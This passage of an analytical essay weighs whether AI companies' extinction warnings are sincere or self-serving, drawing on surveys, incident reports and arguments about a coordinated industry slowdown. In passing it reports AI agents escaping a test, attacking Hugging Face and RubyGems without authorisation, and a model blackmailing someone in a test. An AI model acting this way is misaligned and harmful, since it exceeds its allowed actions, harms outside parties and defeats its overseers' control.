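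Sacks makes a causal claim too. In August 2026 he said that federal testing of new models would delay American companies so badly that China would win. Checking this would require studying how quickly regulators work and how far behind the Chinese companies are, not Amodei's motives.

The linguist Emily Bender makes a different accusation, which Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes from a BBC article. She thinks warnings about humanity's destruction draw attention away from the environmental damage and labour exploitation that AI companies cause now. She also calls the companies' claims about their products' power "unsubstantiated". This second criticism is about evidence, so it could be true even if nobody wanted to distract anyone.

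Others say that the companies use fear as marketing. Quanta Magazine (2026) suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because this is "the best advertising money can't buy". Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Wimbish and Dayen's *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (American Prospect, 2026) suggests that the real reason the companies want a slowdown could be that they are spending investors' money so fast. But it also describes the public's reaction as "mass panic", which implies that people are more afraid than they should be, and the companies' finances can't show that.

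Several critics distrust the companies and are also concerned about AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's worry is genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", then explains how to organise safety talks. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. These positions are consistent, because a company can propose a self-serving remedy for a real hazard.

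James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the clearest example of Bulverism. In the center's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he writes of people who call AI an existential threat: "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not". He then attributes their belief to the memory of nuclear weapons, a loss of faith in democracy and the commercial appeal of horror stories.

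Lewis's one argument that they are wrong is that earlier predictions of famine, overpopulation and other disasters failed. This is a fair reason to start out sceptical of new predictions of doom, but it can't justify certainty about a technology those predictions didn't concern. One of his examples also weakens his argument. In 2019 a pundit predicted that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and Lewis counts this as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million. The pundit got the number wrong, but anyone who had prepared for a pandemic on his advice would have been glad they did.

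A single adjective can also imply that a risk is not real. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, and contrasts them with AI's "imagined" potential to wipe out humanity. The listed harms are real, but that is no evidence that the other danger is imaginary.

### What each motive predicts

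A company that wanted to advertise its models would behave differently from one that wanted to avoid lawsuits, but critics often treat evidence for one alleged motive as evidence for all of them.

| Alleged motive | What the company would probably do |
|---|---|
| Marketing | Publicise frightening incidents, especially when raising money |
| Distraction | Talk about extinction and resist rules on present harms |
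| Shutting out rivals | Seek rules that cost smaller or newer competitors more |
| Limiting liability | Seek legal protection in return for following safety rules |
| Saving money | Seek a joint slowdown that lets every company spend less |

*Marketing.* Quanta Magazine reports that when OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a safety document with a frightening story about the model's behaviour but left out the prompts and interventions that humans had supplied. This selective reporting justifies asking for the full record whenever a company describes an alarming test.

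Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of Amodei's November proposals. One morning's trading is weak evidence of why the price rose, and even weaker evidence of what Amodei intended. But the rise weakens the argument that he must be sincere because his warnings cost his company money.

Other evidence does not fit the marketing explanation well. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a software service. A company that used such incidents as advertisements should have wanted to publicise them, but according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report the attack, and the Wall Street Journal broke the story in September. Kommersant's *Axios*, a summary of an Axios article, reports that politicians in Washington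 accuse Anthropic of withholding information about incidents that affected government websites. It is plausible that companies like frightening stories that make their models look clever and dislike those that make the company look careless, but this is a narrower theory than "fear sells".

The motive of shutting out rivals has better support. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would burden newcomers more than established companies, though it accepts that Amodei may have some good intentions. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in the 1970s that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Trump asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. This motive would also answer his question, since they might be seeking rules that would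 bankrupt their rivals.

Anthropic replies that the laws it has supported exempt small developers, as Freedom Bunker notes. That exemption protects a start-up with ten employees but not a well-funded challenger just large enough to fall under the rules.

The leading AI companies' political spending is divided, whereas one would expect them to support safety rules together if those rules protected them as a group. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helps fund Leading the Future, a political group that backs the AI industry, while Anthropic gave $40 million this year to a rival group that supports regulation, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety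 law. So the capture theory fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Even for Anthropic, testing the theory means reading the proposed rules and asking who would pay for them.

*Limiting liability.* Sacks suggests that the companies want an approval process to replace product liability. If so, we would expect them to favor rules that limit their liability, but Amodei opposes such limits in his November essay. He says that regulation should not weaken existing liability, that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes the relevant passages.

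Public essays are easy to write, though. Sacks responded that Amodei's lobbyists had been pushing for something else. If he is right, the lobbyists' drafts and letters to Congress would show it, and those documents would be far better evidence than either man's account of the other's character.

In Sacks's second version of the liability theory, the companies want to slow down because they could face enormous legal claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. This version assumes that the models are dangerous, since a company has little reason to fear lawsuits over harm its product can't cause.

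*Saving money.* A company running out of cash might well welcome an agreement under which everyone spent less on training. But Karpf mentions that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row, and OpenAI postponed a share sale that would have raised a great deal of money. OpenAI might have done this because it expected investors to dislike its accounts, so the delay doesn't refute the theory, though it isn't what one would expect from a company short of cash.

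### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Researchers have tested part of the distraction theory, which gives it an advantage over the others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants saw news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants then said how worried they were about various dangers.

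The headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with. The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, describes the study as the first systematic evidence on the question.

The experiments measured the headlines' effect, not the companies' motives. A company might hope to distract people and fail, or distract them without meaning to. So Bender could be right about what the companies want even though the headlines didn't distract people.

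Hoes and Gilardi also tested only one way distraction could happen. Someone answering a survey can worry about two things at once, but a legislature has limited days and a newspaper has limited pages. BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* reports the critics' theory that companies benefit if people stay fixated on apocalypse. To test that theory properly, researchers would have to check whether bills about surveillance or working conditions stall when extinction is in the news. Their result makes the theory less likely, because legislators usually respond to what voters worry about, but doesn't rule it out.

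### Do only the companies give these warnings?

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest defence of the companies' sincerity in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that independent experts are just as worried as the companies, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that many people have given up money to raise the alarm. He concludes that the stories about corporate motives are "clearly false". His evidence is good, but it doesn't fully support that conclusion.

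His main evidence about independent experts is a 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research.

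This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the worry to sell products, but weaker evidence about the danger itself, because these researchers know a lot about building AI but have no record of predicting catastrophes. It is also hard to say whether their concern has grown. An earlier AI Impacts survey found that roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of *more than* 10%. Many people answer such questions with exactly 10%, so the two figures aren't comparable.

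A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Industry engineers and researchers averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. If working in industry made people exaggerate the danger, the industry group should have agreed less than the academics.

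The comparison is rough because only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. Fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, and they could have worked for any company that uses machine learning. The survey is weak evidence about chief executives, but it suggests that the sharpest division is between safety researchers and everyone else, and that an industry salary doesn't explain it.

Alexander's other examples of independent experts are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent the methods behind modern AI. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is true of Bengio, an academic, but Hinton had worked at Google for ten years when he left in 2023, as Alexander mentions just beforehand. So Hinton belongs with the people who left companies rather than with experts who had no ties to the industry. His warning is still worth hearing, partly because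 he had seen a leading company from the inside and no longer needed to please it.

The second part of the case concerns timing. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion about how to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI. Amodei took part, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent one. So both the warning and part of the remedy are older than Anthropic, and Amodei can't have invented them to sell its products.

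The third part is about people who risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kim reports that Coxon left Anthropic before his stock options vested, so he gave up the right to buy shares. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* questions the timing of his warning, so close to Anthropic's IPO, but if he had wanted to profit from the IPO, he would have done better to stay.

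Like the warning from the developer with unsold houses, these resignations are evidence of danger only to the extent that the people who left had seen something outsiders hadn't. But the news covers resignations in protest and leaves out engineers who looked at the same models and weren't alarmed. One would need to know how many of those engineers there were to decide how much weight to give the people who left.

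### What Alexander's evidence leaves open

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still distrust the companies. One reason they give is that the outside experts aren't independent. Hot Air describes a network of evaluators, funders and friends around Anthropic. The American Conservative focuses on METR, the research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack and that Amodei suggests as an evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who is Amodei's sister.

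Such ties matter when they mean that several warnings come from one source, as when a second wall company copies the first one's survey. They are a good reason not to count METR and Anthropic as two independent sources, but they give little reason to dismiss 1,580 conference authors unless someone can show that most of them depend on the same funders.

Shared convictions are harder to rule out than shared funding as an explanation for why safety researchers agree. Field found that the experts who knew the least about AI safety research were also the least worried, and infers that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so concern might lead to familiarity rather than result from it. Many of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship, which makes it even harder to treat their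 agreement as independent judgements.

The critics' second reply, that a sincere person can be biased, is correct and is the main weakness of the claim that the motive stories are "clearly false". Like a Korean doctor who believed in thyroid scans and earned money from them, Amodei could believe every word of his essays and still find it easier to think of remedies that suit Anthropic. Karpf makes this point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned.

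Critics can also say that Amodei's opinions from 2013 don't explain why he changed his mind about when to slow down. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down, and his company was preparing to sell shares.

He offers an explanation of his own, which is that AI began to accelerate its own development and that the agents attacked Hugging Face. Unlike his state of mind, these are events that other people can investigate. If they happened roughly as he describes, they are a sufficient reason for a worried person to become more worried, and the share sale isn't needed to explain the change. (It might have influenced him all the same.)

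Alexander's evidence about timing makes it less likely that Amodei is lying, but it also makes his warning less informative, which is a problem for the companies' defenders. The more firmly Amodei has believed in the danger since 2013, the more likely he was to issue a warning in 2026 whatever the models were doing. Similarly, support for Sunday bar closures is less informative when it comes from Baptists who would want them whatever the effect on crime. A warning like Amodei's would be stronger evidence of danger if it came from someone who had spent years dismissing it.

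### Why don't they just slow down alone?

Sacks's "go ahead" is the most effective reply to the companies because it seems to expose a contradiction. If Amodei thinks building AI too fast could be catastrophic, he doesn't need an act of Congress to tell his own staff to slow down. Karpf makes a similar point about money, noting that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO.

The usual answer is that a company that slowed down alone would achieve little. In his November essay, Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November, which already cast doubt on the "duopoly" of Anthropic and OpenAI that Sacks described in September. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*,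 CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. One ordinary delay would erase a lead that small, and a rival that cared less about safety might then take the lead.

A company might believe its own warning and still not stop. Suppose its leaders think the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if every company races, 9.5% if only theirs slows down, and 4% if they all do. Slowing down alone would cost the company a great deal and reduce the danger by half a percentage point. A law that slowed every company would reduce it by six points without putting theirs at a disadvantage. So the leaders would ask for a law and keep building in the meantime.

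A company that didn't believe the warning and wanted to burden its rivals might also carry on without slowing down, so a failure to slow down is by itself poor evidence of whether a company believes the warning.

Sacks is right that no company needs permission to slow down by itself. But Holland & Knight explains that American antitrust law could treat a joint promise to slow down as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which is why Amodei asks for government support. An antitrust exemption would carry its own risk, since companies could use meetings about safety to discuss prices too. Altman said that OpenAI could begin safety work without waiting for an exemption or new laws. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI had already paused the training of its newest model for a little over two weeks.

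Both companies have therefore done some of what Sacks demanded. Besides the six-week delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from improving its models to safety work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. These steps are small compared with what Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic waits 14 days before a new model may help build its successor, while he proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90. We would expect this gap if waiting puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its rivals don't wait, but also if the company prefers its competitors to share the burden.

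Something does remain of the challenge. In the invented example, half a percentage point sounds trivial, but there are about 8 billion people in the world:

0.005 × 8,000,000,000 = 40,000,000

If the catastrophe were human extinction, a company that slowed down on its own would save 40 million lives on average. A company that cared mainly about its business might still refuse to slow down, but one that says safety comes first needs a better reason to refuse than that its rivals would overtake it.

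Amodei answers that Anthropic makes everyone safer by staying near the front, because other companies copy its good practices to compete for staff and customers. He calls this a "race to the top", and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its idea of good practice isn't nearly good enough. His objection is a causal claim that the remedy amplifies the hazard, like the argument about giving chalk to a falling climber, and he thinks the danger is greater than Amodei says.

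So the challenge is a serious criticism of Anthropic's strategy. It is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings, since plenty of people smoke even though they know it causes cancer, and it is almost no evidence about whether the warnings are true.

### When the sceptics have investments

People who worry about AI also explain away opposing views by pointing to financial interests. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* describes a draft resolution by progressive members of the House of Representatives, which says that Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had personal investments in at least 449 companies with ties to AI while he pushed to remove government obstacles. Alexander lists experts who fear AI, then adds in brackets that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

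These facts are relevant in the same limited way as Anthropic's share price. They are a reason to give less weight to Sacks's or LeCun's reassurances, but they aren't evidence that AI is dangerous.

The investments also don't weaken arguments that people can check for themselves. Sacks's point that each company can slow down without permission is correct whatever he owns. LeCun's technical reasons for doubting that AI will become uncontrollable deserve the same scrutiny as Hinton's reasons for fearing it. It would be inconsistent to complain that critics speculate about Amodei's motives and then dismiss LeCun's arguments because of his financial interests.

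In Field's survey, industry staff were slightly more inclined than academics to say that people overstate the danger. The difference was 0.3 on a five-point scale, and very few respondents worked in industry, so there may be no real difference to attribute to their salaries.

### How much should we discount the companies' word?

It depends on what the companies are saying. A general warning from the head of an AI company should count for little. Suppose that Amodei had a 95% chance of publishing a warning like September's if the danger was serious, and an 80% chance if it wasn't, because of his long-held beliefs and his company's interests. (Both numbers are guesses.) The likelihood ratio would be:

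0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.19

A reader who had put the chance of serious danger at 10% should raise it to about 12% after reading the essay. If she had raised it to 40% because she thought the essay was by a disinterested expert, she should move most of the way back to 10% when she learns about his shares and his history. She shouldn't go below 10%, because none of the alleged motives would make him more likely to warn of danger when there is none than when there is.

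When a company makes a specific report, such as that its model blackmailed someone in a test, the main worry is what it left out. Outsiders should therefore ask for the prompts, the number of attempts and the tests in which nothing happened. Once they have these, the company's motive matters much less. The need for this information is also the best argument for letting evaluators into the companies, provided that the companies don't choose and pay them. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Such a contract gives Accenture an obvious reason to keep its client happy.

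Reports that hurt the company are more credible. OpenAI gained nothing obvious from losing control of 1,200 agents, and it interrupted its own training afterwards. Even if METR's ties to Anthropic made it too eager to find fault with Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI could dispute the findings, and Hugging Face, a separate company, could examine its own systems. The attack on RubyGems is stronger evidence because OpenAI did not publicize it.

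So the motive claim barely weakens the evidence from recorded incidents, the opinions of researchers who don't work for the companies, or technical arguments that outsiders can check. How much danger this evidence shows is a separate question. Amodei concedes that the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did very little economic damage. But the attack shows that AI agents can escape from a test and cooperate against targets that nobody gave them, which many people would have called science fiction a few years earlier. Inferring a risk of human extinction from this requires further assumptions about how capable such agents will become and whether anyone could stop them. Critics who want to show that the danger is small should challenge those assumptions.
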